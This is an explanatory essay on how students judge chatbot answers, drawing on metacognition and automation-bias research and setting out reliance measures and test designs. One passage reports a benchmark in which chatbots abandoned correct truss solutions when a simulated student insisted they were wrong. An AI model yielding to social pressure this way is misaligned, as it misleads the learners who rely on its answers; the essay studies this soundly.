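# How students judge chatbot answers: metacognition, automation bias and training

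## What judging a chatbot's answer asks of a student

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that run on large language models and reply in ordinary sentences. Their answers may be right or wrong, so a student who asks one for help has to decide whether to accept, check or reject what it says. Two ideas from psychology, metacognition and automation bias, are relevant to this decision. Metacognition is knowing about, monitoring and steering one's own thinking, and psychologists have studied it under that name since the 1970s. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgment. Researchers first described it in work on aircraft cockpits. Both ideas are older than chatbots, and neither fits them perfectly.

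Suppose a first-year physics student has a homework problem asking how far a cart travels in 10 seconds. A graph shows the cart's velocity rising in a straight line from zero to 6 metres per second over the first 4 seconds, then holding steady. The distance is the area under the line, which is 12 metres from the triangle plus 36 from the rectangle, or 48 metres. The student photographs the page and asks a chatbot. The chatbot names the right method, splits the area correctly and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but it answers 51 metres because it puts the bend in the graph at 3 seconds instead of 4.

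The case is invented, but chatbots still make this type of error. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) gave three leading models a physics test that was not yet public, and found that misreading pictures limited their performance more than poor reasoning did.

Between opening the chatbot and moving on to the next problem, the student makes four judgments, probably without noticing most of them. She judges whether she already knows how to solve the problem, whether 51 is right, whether the answer is worth checking, and whether she has learned enough to solve a similar problem in an exam. Checking would take about ten seconds, using a finger to trace the graph. The four judgments depend on each other. If she knew the method and worked the problem first, she has her own answer, 48, to compare with the chatbot's 51. If she went straight to the chatbot,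 she has only its text and the graph, and she has to think of looking at the graph again.

### Monitoring and control

John Flavell, an American developmental psychologist, coined the term metacognition, and his 1979 article became the usual starting point for the field. He separated metacognitive knowledge, which is what people believe about themselves as thinkers and about tasks and strategies, from metacognitive experiences, which are feelings that arise during a task. The student's belief that she is bad at graphs is metacognitive knowledge, while a moment of doubt at the words "3 seconds" is a metacognitive experience. In one of Flavell's examples from 1976, which is close to the chatbot case, it occurs to someone that they should double-check something before accepting it as fact.

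Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, turned the idea into a model with two levels. At the object level, a person remembers, reads and calculates. At the meta-level, they keep an updated picture of how that work is going. Monitoring is updating this picture with information from the object level, and control is using the picture to start, continue or stop the work. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control provides no information of its own, so without monitoring a person would be directing the work without knowing how it was going.

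In the cart problem, monitoring covers the student's sense of whether she knows the method, how sure she is that 51 is right, and how ready she feels for the exam. Control is what she does in response, such as putting her finger on the graph, asking the chatbot again, or closing the window.

Nelson and Narens were writing about people who judge the contents of their own memory, but the 51 came from outside the student's memory. She monitors her confidence in it, and that confidence can rest on poor cues. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes one of them, fluency, the ease with which a person processes information. Fluent responses are often correct, but people reasoning in a hurry can take the ease of their own responses as a sign that they are right. A chatbot's explanation is easy to read whether or not the student could have written any of it.

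Nelson and Narens also distinguish kinds of monitoring by when they happen. Before studying, people judge how hard something will be to learn. During or after study, they judge how well they will remember it, or whether they know something they cannot currently recall. After answering, they judge how confident they are in the answer. The judgments about future learning and recall do not correlate highly with one another, which is some reason to doubt that a student who predicts her exam marks well will also be good at sensing a wrong answer.

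Monitoring can fail while control works as it should. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item on a list until they were sure they would get it 100% right on a later test. They then recalled 49% of the items. The students stopped when they felt sure, as instructed, but they were wrong to feel sure. Their *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was poor. They had only one study session per item, so the experiment does not show what repeated study would do. A student who rereads a chatbot's solution until it makes sense and then closes the window may be making the same mistake.

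It can also go the other way. The student may notice that the bend looks closer to 4 seconds, and write down 51 anyway.

### Automation bias

Psychologists encountered that second failure in aviation. Airlines had introduced automated systems largely to reduce human error, but in the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, suspected that the systems were also causing a new kind of error. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

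Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported one of the founding experiments on automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA whose first study has the same sample size and error rates, describes the procedure in more detail. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, half with an automated monitoring aid and half without. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took steady attention. Meanwhile, they had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone.

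There were 100 such events over eight trials. For the aided group, the aid announced events and recommended what to press, but it gave no prompt on six of them, and on another six its prompt contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told this group that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Skitka's averages per participant were these:

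| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce (omission) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False prompts followed, of 6 (commission) | 3.92 | no prompts to follow |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the aided group missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the unaided group, and followed 65% of the false prompts. Only one aided participant resisted all six false prompts, while nearly a quarter followed all of them.

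The bottom row of the table matters as much as the top two. In their abstract, Skitka and her co-authors describe the unaided group as the better performers, which was true on the events where the aid failed to give a prompt. Over the whole session, however, the aided group did better because the aid was usually right. Similarly, a good chatbot could raise a class's homework marks while making students less likely to catch its few wrong answers.

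Both kinds of error can occur in the cart problem. The student commits an error of commission if she copies down 51 with the graph in front of her. She commits an error of omission if she solves the problem herself but writes "48 metres per second" by mistake, asks the chatbot to check her solution, and hands it in when the reply does not mention the unit.

The participants followed the aid even though they knew it was fallible, and blind faith does not explain this very well. On a questionnaire after the flights, they put its reliability at about 81 to 82% on average, when it was actually 94%, though some may have grown more sceptical along the way. There is a better clue in their answers to two other items, about whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Participants who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44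 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. A questionnaire given afterwards to 39 people cannot establish a cause, but the result fits Skitka's remark to Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts and put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer.

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list or calculator. It is harmless in itself. A student who has a chatbot multiply 6 by 7 has offloaded some arithmetic, but she gives up much more if she also relies on it to judge whether the answer is right. More extreme forms of this reliance include cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, and metacognitive laziness, which is leaving the planning, monitoring and evaluation of one's learning to an AI.

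The undergraduates in the experiment were novices, but experience does not seem to solve the problem. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which pilots received a false message of an engine fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards, they answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the rule but did not act on it, which in Nelson and Narens's terms looks more like a failure of control than a gap in knowledge. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research up to then, concluded that complacency, the closely related habit of watching an automated system too little, affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not remove it.

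Much of the later research also comes from workplaces. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, and the fields of most concern are healthcare, law and public administration. Findings about pilots or clinicians are a reason to look for the same errors in students, but they are not evidence of how often students make them.

### Misuse and disuse

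People can rely on a machine too little as well as too much. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* to mean relying on automation when one should not, and *disuse* to mean failing to rely on it when one should. "Misuse" here does not mean cheating. A student who copies down the 51 in good faith is misusing the chatbot, even with the teacher's full permission to use it. Breaking the rules to get an answer is not misuse in this sense if the student checks the answer properly.

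According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly starts with false alarms. Suppose a fire breaks out on one day in a thousand, and a detector goes off wrongly on one day in a hundred. The staff will hear about ten false alarms for every real one. Eventually someone will switch the detector off, even if it has never missed a fire. The designers gave too little thought to how rare fires are when they set its sensitivity.

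The physics student could similarly lose marks over the 51, decide that chatbots cannot read graphs, and the following week reject a correct answer in favour of her own wrong one. For single answers, the usual term for following wrong advice is over-reliance, and the term for rejecting or ignoring correct advice is under-reliance. Telling students to "be more sceptical" reduces over-reliance but may well increase under-reliance.

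### How a chatbot differs from an alarm

A chatbot explains its answers, carries on a conversation and will attempt nearly anything a student types in, whereas an alarm signals one kind of event and an autopilot holds a course.

A chatbot's explanation helps a student who reads it closely. The error in the cart problem is visible in the words "3 seconds", whereas an alarm comes with no explanation. But the explanation is not independent evidence. Skitka's participants had separate gauges that they knew to be accurate, and the physics student has a graph. A student who has asked for the causes of a war, or for a summary of a book she has not read, may have only the chatbot's account, in which everything after the first mistake can follow logically.

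A student can object to a chatbot's answer or ask again, but how well this works as a check depends on the model. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. In one condition, the models received a correct solution and a message from a simulated student insisting it was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers did not test the same solutions with a neutral question, so it is unknown how many of these rejections were due to the pressure. With the weaker models, a student who doubts a correct answer can talk the chatbot out of it.

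Asking the same question again can also fail to reveal an error, because a chatbot may repeat it. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, each model answered every item 30 times. When a model was wrong, it tended to pick the same wrong option repeatedly, while students' errors were more scattered. Three replies of 51 metres might therefore all come from the same misreading.

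Chatbots answer a wide range of questions and have no single error rate, unlike the flight aid, which did one narrow job with one level of reliability. Their error rates still differ widely late in 2026. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR just before the US midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test of seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about the logistics of voting were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. Across all the election questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. On the voting questions, the rate ranged from one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude.

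Chatbots are also uneven on schoolwork, though usually more accurate. The models Apostolakis and colleagues tested solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the truss problems. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026), all five chatbots got full marks on an exam question about objects and classes, but ChatGPT averaged 1.4 points out of 2 on a graphics question and had trouble recognising the image. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), earlier models did worse on the harder items in a game theory course, and newer models did better on them.

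Better chatbots make the student's job easier on average, but possibly harder when an answer is wrong, because a student who has had twenty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that one model erred on about 1 in 22 questions about recent news and another on about 1 in 7. It argues that a system that is right 95% of the time encourages reliance in a way that one that is right 70% of the time does not.

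Students seem fairly untroubled by this. Apostolakis and colleagues report a spring 2026 survey of a statics course at Boston University, in which 84.2% of the students who answered thought, at the end of the semester, that they could tell a right AI solution to a mechanics problem from a wrong one. The survey measured students' opinion of their own ability, and it would take a test with wrong answers in it to find out whether they would have caught the 51.

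## How to measure whether students accept right answers and reject wrong ones

To test students' judgment, a researcher gives them answers known to be right or wrong and records whether they accept each one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) set the strict target that people should follow an AI's recommendation if and only if it is correct. A question with one right answer has four possible outcomes.

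| | Student follows the advice | Student rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right answer | Wrong answer (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong answer (over-reliance) | Right answer, or a different wrong one |

Only the bottom right cell can include both right and wrong final answers. A student who rejects the chatbot's 51 metres may work out the correct answer, 48, or may misread the graph in another way and write 44.

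### Why the first answer matters

Suppose the chatbot had read the graph properly and said 48, and the student handed in 48. This counts as a success in the table, but it could have happened in several ways. She might have worked out 48 beforehand, so that the chatbot only confirmed it. She might have had 51, looked at the graph again and corrected her answer. Or she might have copied the chatbot's answer without checking it. If the researcher recorded her answer before the advice appeared, the first case is easy to separate from the other two. Her responses to wrong advice on other questions then help the researcher tell checking from copying.

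Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built their measures around this point. They borrowed a procedure from research on human advisers, in which a person answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. They leave out every question on which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from such a question whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. From the remaining questions they calculate two ratios:

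- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the times a person was wrong at first and received right advice, the share in which they switched to it.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the times a person was right at first and received wrong advice, the share in which they kept their own answer.

Suppose a student answers 20 questions. On eight of them she is wrong and the chatbot is right, and she switches to its answer on six, so her RAIR is 0.75. On four she is right and the chatbot is wrong, and she keeps her own answer on only one, so her RSR is 0.25. On the other eight they agree, so neither ratio counts them. If a researcher reports only one ratio, the choice determines whether she looks good or bad. A student who judged every answer perfectly would score 1 on both.

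Schemmer and colleagues used questions with two options, so when a participant and the advice were both wrong, they had given the same answer. Schoolwork often allows more than two answers, so a student and a chatbot can be wrong in different ways. For example, a student might answer 44 and then see the chatbot answer 51, when neither is correct. Neither ratio covers this case, so a researcher using open questions should count such cases separately.

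Asking students for a first answer also changes the situation the researcher wants to observe, since many students doing homework would go straight to the chatbot. The procedure therefore measures how well students judge advice after they have tried the problem, and may overestimate the judgment of those who usually do not try first.

### From judgments to marks

Four quantities connect students' judgments to their final marks. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's advice that is right, *h* the share of right advice students follow, *f* the share of wrong advice they follow, and *r* the share of rejected wrong advice they replace with a right answer.

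Students follow right advice on a share *a·h* of all questions and wrong advice on a share (1 − *a*)·*f*. Adding the two gives overall reliance:

overall reliance = *a·h* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

Right answers also come from two places. Students get a question right if they follow right advice, or if they reject wrong advice and find the right answer themselves. When there is only one right answer, rejecting right advice always produces a wrong one, so it adds nothing:

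final accuracy = *a·h* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)·*r*

The table compares two invented classes. Class one follows nearly all the advice it gets, while class two is more selective. In both, students who reject wrong advice find the right answer half the time (*r* = 0.5). The table also gives *d*′, which measures how well each class tells right advice from wrong, and *c*, which measures how ready each class is to follow advice in general.

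| | Class one | Class two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right advice followed (*h*) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Share of wrong advice followed (*f*) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.90 | −0.08 |
| Final accuracy if the chatbot is right 80% of the time | 75% | 67% |
| Final accuracy if the chatbot is right 50% of the time | 52.5% | 55% |

With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, class one gets 0.8 × 0.90 = 72% of the questions right by accepting right answers, and another 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 3% by rejecting wrong answers and solving the problem. The corresponding figures for class two are 60% and 7%. Class two therefore scores 67%, eight points below class one's 75%, even though it is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

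The order reverses with a chatbot that is right half the time, and class two does better. Class one's advantage on right advice is 0.15 × *a*, where *a* is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right. Class two's advantage on wrong advice is (0.70 − 0.30) × 0.5 × (1 − *a*), or 0.20 × (1 − *a*). The two advantages are equal when *a* is 0.20 ÷ 0.35, about 0.57, and class one does better when *a* is higher than that.

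A third class that copied every answer without reading it would score 80% with the better chatbot and beat both other classes. So when a chatbot is usually right, students who are better at judging its answers can get lower marks than students who are worse at it, and marks alone are not enough to measure how well students judge answers.

Subject knowledge helps class two. If every student who rejected a wrong answer could then solve the problem (*r* = 1), the chatbot accuracy at which the two classes tie would rise to 73%. But with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, class one would still lead by 78% to 74%, because class two rejects a quarter of the right answers.

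### Discrimination and response bias

The quantities *d*′ (read "d prime") and *c* come from signal-detection theory, a model of how people decide when the evidence is uncertain. Imagine that each chatbot answer gives a student some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The student follows any answer whose impression is above some threshold. *Discrimination*, *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. *Response bias*, *c*, is where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between those averages. The formulas are:

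*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. For class one, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.70) is 0.52, a difference of 0.76. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to the decisions of language models, calls a positive *c* conservative. For students, a positive *c* means a general tendency to reject advice, and a negative *c* means a tendency to follow it. A student with a *d*′ of zero follows wrong advice as often as right advice, however sceptical or trusting she is. The formulas assume that students' impressions of right answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones, but researchers usually cannot check this with a short test.

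Short tests can also make *d*′ infinite. If a student follows none of four wrong answers, *f* is 0 and *z*(0) is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, used a common remedy for rates of 0 or 1, adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of items. None out of four becomes 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.10, and four out of four becomes 0.90. A student who accepts all four right answers and rejects all four wrong ones then has a *d*′ of 2.56, the highest possible on that test.

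*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses *d*′ and *c* to analyse ten datasets covering 1,229 people. Some were doctors looking for skin cancer or colon lesions, and others were online participants judging reviews, headlines or videos. None of the tasks was schoolwork. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a strong tendency to reject advice. Berger and colleagues count *h* and *f* only where the person and the AI disagree, so these figures are not comparable with those of the two classes, whose *h* and *f* cover all advice.

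Their mathematical model, however, shows the same thing as the classroom example. When the AI is more accurate than the person, following it more often improves the final result. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The people could have done much better by following the AI more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

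Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why it helps to combine both rates in one formula. They recruited 200 adults, with an average age of 27.5, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For each of 16 hotel reviews, participants judged whether it was genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right about exactly half of them. One group saw only the verdicts, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced each verdict.

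| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants in that group switched from a right answer to a wrong one almost as often (28.1% of the time) as from a wrong answer to a right one (29.6%). By a rough calculation from these averages, their *d*′ was about 0.04, so a general reluctance to switch would explain the figures as well as good judgment would. With the highlighted words, *d*′ was about 0.23, which is still low, and the improvement in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

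Schemmer and colleagues also propose a demanding test of appropriate reliance on AI, in which the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone. Neither group passed. The two invented classes would also fail, since both score below the 80% that the chatbot scores alone.

Reporting only one of the two ratios can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw examples as part of the AI's explanation had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had mattered, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. Examples would have looked like a success or a failure depending on which ratio was reported.

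*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a rate of appropriate reliance, which combines following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Adding explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference chance could easily explain. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice, with no sign that this effect was larger for right advice than for wrong. When most of the advice is right, following it more often can raise the combined rate even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

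### Seeded errors, chat logs and behaviour

All these measures require wrong answers. Researchers usually use *seeded errors*, which are wrong answers they place in a task to see whether people catch them. With seeded errors, every student sees the same mistakes, and the researcher knows where they are. A chatbot's own mistakes may be rare and would differ from student to student.

The errors have to be ones that students could catch. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. They point out that if all the errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it was more accurate than the person, and never follow it if it was less accurate. The misread graph is a fair test because students can check the graph on the page. If the error were a false date in a summary of a book that students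 have not read and cannot look up, the test would only measure how suspicious they are.

A chat log records what a student typed and what the chatbot replied. It can cover a whole semester, and researchers don't have to plant errors to use it. It shows whether a student tried the problem before asking, questioned an answer or pasted in the entire assignment, but not what the student did away from the keyboard. If the physics student traces the graph with her finger and finds the bend at 4 seconds, as she should, the log looks the same as if she had taken a break.

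Recording on-screen behaviour fills some of this gap. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, combined such recording with seeded errors. They gave 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, three tasks each to do with a chatbot based on GPT-4: ranking items by their usefulness for survival, summarising an article and planning a trip. These tasks called for checking by common sense, against the article and by searching online, respectively. The researchers put plausible false information into the chatbot's replies and measured over-reliance by how much of it ended up in the participants' final work. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, switches to other windows and pauses of three seconds or more.

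Participants who relied on the chatbot less tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who relied on it more tended to skip that reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the statement. A teacher reading the chat log might well have taken that question as a sign of critical thinking.

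The study by Liu and colleagues is a limited model for measuring students' judgment because it scored only the acceptance of false information, so a participant who distrusted everything the chatbot wrote would have scored well. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made the task hard to finish without it, which probably encouraged copying. Quick copying can suggest which students to look at more closely, but it is weaker evidence than how they respond to an answer known to be wrong, since a student who already knows the material may also paste quickly.

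### What questionnaires can and cannot show

Questionnaires are by far the easiest instrument to use, and Hossain and Nawmi (2026) make a serious argument for them in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*. Measures such as Schemmer and colleagues' need a distinct piece of advice and a right answer, but a student writing an essay with a chatbot may exchange dozens of messages with it, and there is no single correct essay. Hossain and Nawmi therefore ask students to describe how they work. Their argument is sound for style and structure, but weaker for facts, quotations and references, which can be plainly wrong in an essay too. Liu and colleagues planted false information in a summarising task without much difficulty.

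In Hossain and Nawmi's Generative AI Reliance Types Scale (July 2026), students rate 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements cover four types of reliance. *Strategic* reliance means planning how to use AI and evaluating what it produces. *Instrumental* reliance means giving the AI limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence. *Dependent* reliance means having the AI do most of the work and accepting the results. *Dialogic* reliance means developing ideas in conversation with the AI.

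The researchers defined the types from existing theory, then wrote 25 statements and removed five after three academics reviewed them. Then 382 undergraduates at a public university in the United States, about a quarter of those invited, completed the survey. Hossain and Nawmi compared six possible structures using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together as a theory predicts. The four types did not fit well, but the fit became acceptable when the researchers split strategic reliance into deliberate use and critical evaluation. Students who said they evaluated the AI's output were not necessarily the ones who said they planned their use of it. Answers within each of the resulting five groups of statements were reasonably consistent, and the groups worked similarly for men and women, for first-generation and other students, and for students in and outside the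 sciences.

The validation also showed that one of the deliberate-use statements fit poorly with the others. Students made little distinction between "slightly disagree" and the options next to it, so Hossain and Nawmi recommend a five-point scale in future. They have not yet given the survey to the same students twice to see whether the scores are stable.

A bigger difficulty is that students may not describe themselves accurately. Critical evaluation had the highest average score, 5.11 out of 7, and dependent reliance the lowest, 2.64. Only 17 of the 382 students scored highest on dependence. Hossain and Nawmi interviewed 14 of the students, and half said they had relied heavily on AI in the past, but none of the 14 said they still did. Those students may all have changed, but the researchers acknowledge that the scale may underestimate current dependence. Another student had cut down on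 AI out of fear after a disputed accusation of cheating, and the scale could record this as deliberate planning.

Even perfectly honest responses to the scale would not show whether students accept right answers and reject wrong ones. One item is "I verify facts in text produced by generative AI tools against authoritative sources." A student can do this every time and still miss errors, or check only the answers that were already right. Hossain and Nawmi had no chat logs and no test of whether students caught mistakes. They describe the scale as a way to find students who may need help, and warn against using it to look for misconduct.

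The Metacognitive Laziness Scale, published in May 2026, is shorter and narrower. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, researchers in Hong Kong and Australia adapted its six statements from an older questionnaire about avoiding schoolwork. For example, they changed a statement about choosing easy options at school to one about using AI for assignments "so I don't have to think too hard". Two experts reviewed the statements, and 144 undergraduates in nursing, medicine and other health subjects at a Hong Kong university then used them to rate themselves.

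The six statements appeared to measure a single trait, although one standard measure of fit was worse than researchers normally accept. Students with higher scores reported more boredom and more going through the motions in a course they had just finished, and the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in these reports. Scores had almost no relationship with how hard students said they worked or how much they enjoyed the course. AlphaGalileo reports that the researchers call the results preliminary. They cannot say whether AI makes students lazier or whether students who avoid effort use AI in this way.

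The scale also doesn't show whether a student accepts wrong answers. A student with a high score may hand in very few errors if her chatbot is reliable, and a hard-working student with a low score may trust an explanation that she has read closely but misunderstood. Asking people to report their own lack of monitoring is also awkward, because they can only report it if they have noticed it.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such reports only partly matched behaviour. Participants' answers to a questionnaire about trusting and intending to use an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for only 18% of the differences between people. How often people follow advice is also closer to a measure of response bias than of discrimination.

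In *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, Yi, Chen and Wang (2026) report from earlier research that metacognition questionnaires given before or after a task agree only weakly with measures taken during it, such as logs or recordings of people thinking aloud. They attribute this to questionnaires capturing what learners believe about their strategies, while the other measures capture what learners do. Working with a chatbot may widen the gap, because students are then reporting on work they only partly did themselves.

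Yi and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of metacognition among people learning a second language with AI, nearly all of them in higher education. All but one of the 56 studies that appeared after the release of ChatGPT measured whether students said they planned, monitored or evaluated their work, and 37 relied on self-reports alone. Only one measured metacognitive accuracy, meaning whether students correctly judged their own knowledge, and that study used an AI system that diagnoses errors, not a chatbot.

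In that one study, students judged how well they had learned each item and then took a test on the same items. The researchers could then calculate calibration and *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A student who is 70% sure of every answer and gets 70% of them right is well calibrated overall but has no metacognitive sensitivity, because her confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

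Of the 16 post-ChatGPT studies that compared students who used AI with students who did not, 13 reported positive results for metacognition. But Yi and colleagues argue that such studies could hardly have detected whether students overestimated their own ability. To do so, a study would need a comparison without AI, a record of what students did during the task and a measure of whether their judgments were accurate. Only one of the 60 studies had all three.

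### How to test a training programme

A sound test of a workshop on evaluating chatbot answers would have students judge answers. A questionnaire before and after the workshop would mostly measure whether students had learned what they were supposed to say.

The test has to contain both right and wrong advice. Suppose class one attends a workshop that only tells students to be more suspicious. Afterwards, they follow 47% of wrong answers, down from 70%, but also only 75% of right ones, down from 90%. Their *d*′ is 0.75, almost unchanged. The workshop would look successful on a test with only wrong answers, but with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, it would cut the class's final accuracy from 75% to about 65%.

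It is harder to choose how much of the advice should be wrong. If half of it is wrong, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, students may notice and become more careful than they are at home. If only 5% is wrong, a test of 20 questions contains a single error. Skitka's flight task could use a realistic proportion because it included 100 events, but few teachers can ask for that many answers. A reasonable compromise is perhaps 20 questions, with wrong advice on six to eight of them. The accuracy formula can then give an estimate for a more reliable chatbot if students would behave the same way with it, which they may not.

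Even eight wrong chatbot answers are too few to measure one student precisely. A student who follows wrong advice half the time in the long run has a nearly 30% chance of following either two or fewer of the eight, or six or more. The results are better suited to comparing groups than to grading individuals.

A randomly chosen comparison group should receive other teaching of the same length, preferably an ordinary lesson on the same subject. Without this group, the teacher cannot tell the effect of the workshop from that of an extra month of physics or of practice with the test. If whole classes have to stay together, each group needs several classes, because two classes can differ for many reasons besides the workshop.

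Students also need different questions before and after the workshop, or they may remember where the errors were. The two sets should match in difficulty, share of wrong advice and kinds of error, and half the students should take them in the opposite order in case one set is easier. The second set should include some kinds of error that the workshop did not cover, because a student who has practised on misread graphs may have learned to check graphs, which is useful, but not to judge answers more generally.

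For each question, students would give an answer and their confidence in it, see the chatbot's answer, and then give a final answer and their confidence again. These responses are enough to calculate *d*′, RAIR, RSR and calibration. A few questions would skip the first answer, to show what students do when they aren't required to try the problem first. The instructions should mention that the chatbot can be wrong, and the teacher should correct every planted error at the end.

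A test on the day of the workshop measures students' judgment while the warning is fresh. A second test some weeks later, without a reminder, would show whether any effect has lasted. Yi and colleagues cite a study that followed 2,126 secondary-school language learners over three years and found that their use of metacognitive strategies went up and down, so a single measurement may reflect a temporary state.

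Students should also solve some comparable problems without AI. If the trained group does better on these too, part of its improvement with the chatbot may come from knowing more physics. If it does worse, students may have become better at checking a chatbot's solutions while getting less practice at producing their own.

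## Deciding whether you already know: students' confidence in themselves

Before a student asks a chatbot a question, she has some idea of whether she could answer it herself. That idea affects whether she asks and, if the chatbot disagrees with her, whose answer she hands in. If she can settle the disagreement by checking, as the physics student could by tracing the graph, she should. Often she can't or won't, so she has to choose an answer based on how much she trusts herself and the chatbot.

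The simple rule for a student choosing between her own answer and a chatbot's is to pick whichever is more likely to be right. She can't apply the rule directly, because she knows neither probability. She has to rely on her confidence in herself and in the chatbot, and either can be badly wrong.

### What misplaced confidence costs

Suppose a student takes a practice test of true-or-false questions. On her own she gets 55% right, but she feels 80% sure of each answer. The chatbot is right 75% of the time, and she knows this. Because 80 is more than 75, she keeps her own answer whenever the chatbot disagrees, and scores 55%. If she had followed the chatbot every time, she would have scored 75%, so her overconfidence lowers her score by 20 percentage points.

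The whole loss comes from the questions they disagree on. If her mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, they will disagree on about 38 questions. The chatbot will be right on 27 of them and she on 11, a difference of 16 questions, or 20% of the test. She is right on 55% of all the questions but on only 29% of those where the chatbot contradicts her. A disagreement should therefore make her less sure of her answer, even before she reads the chatbot's reasons.

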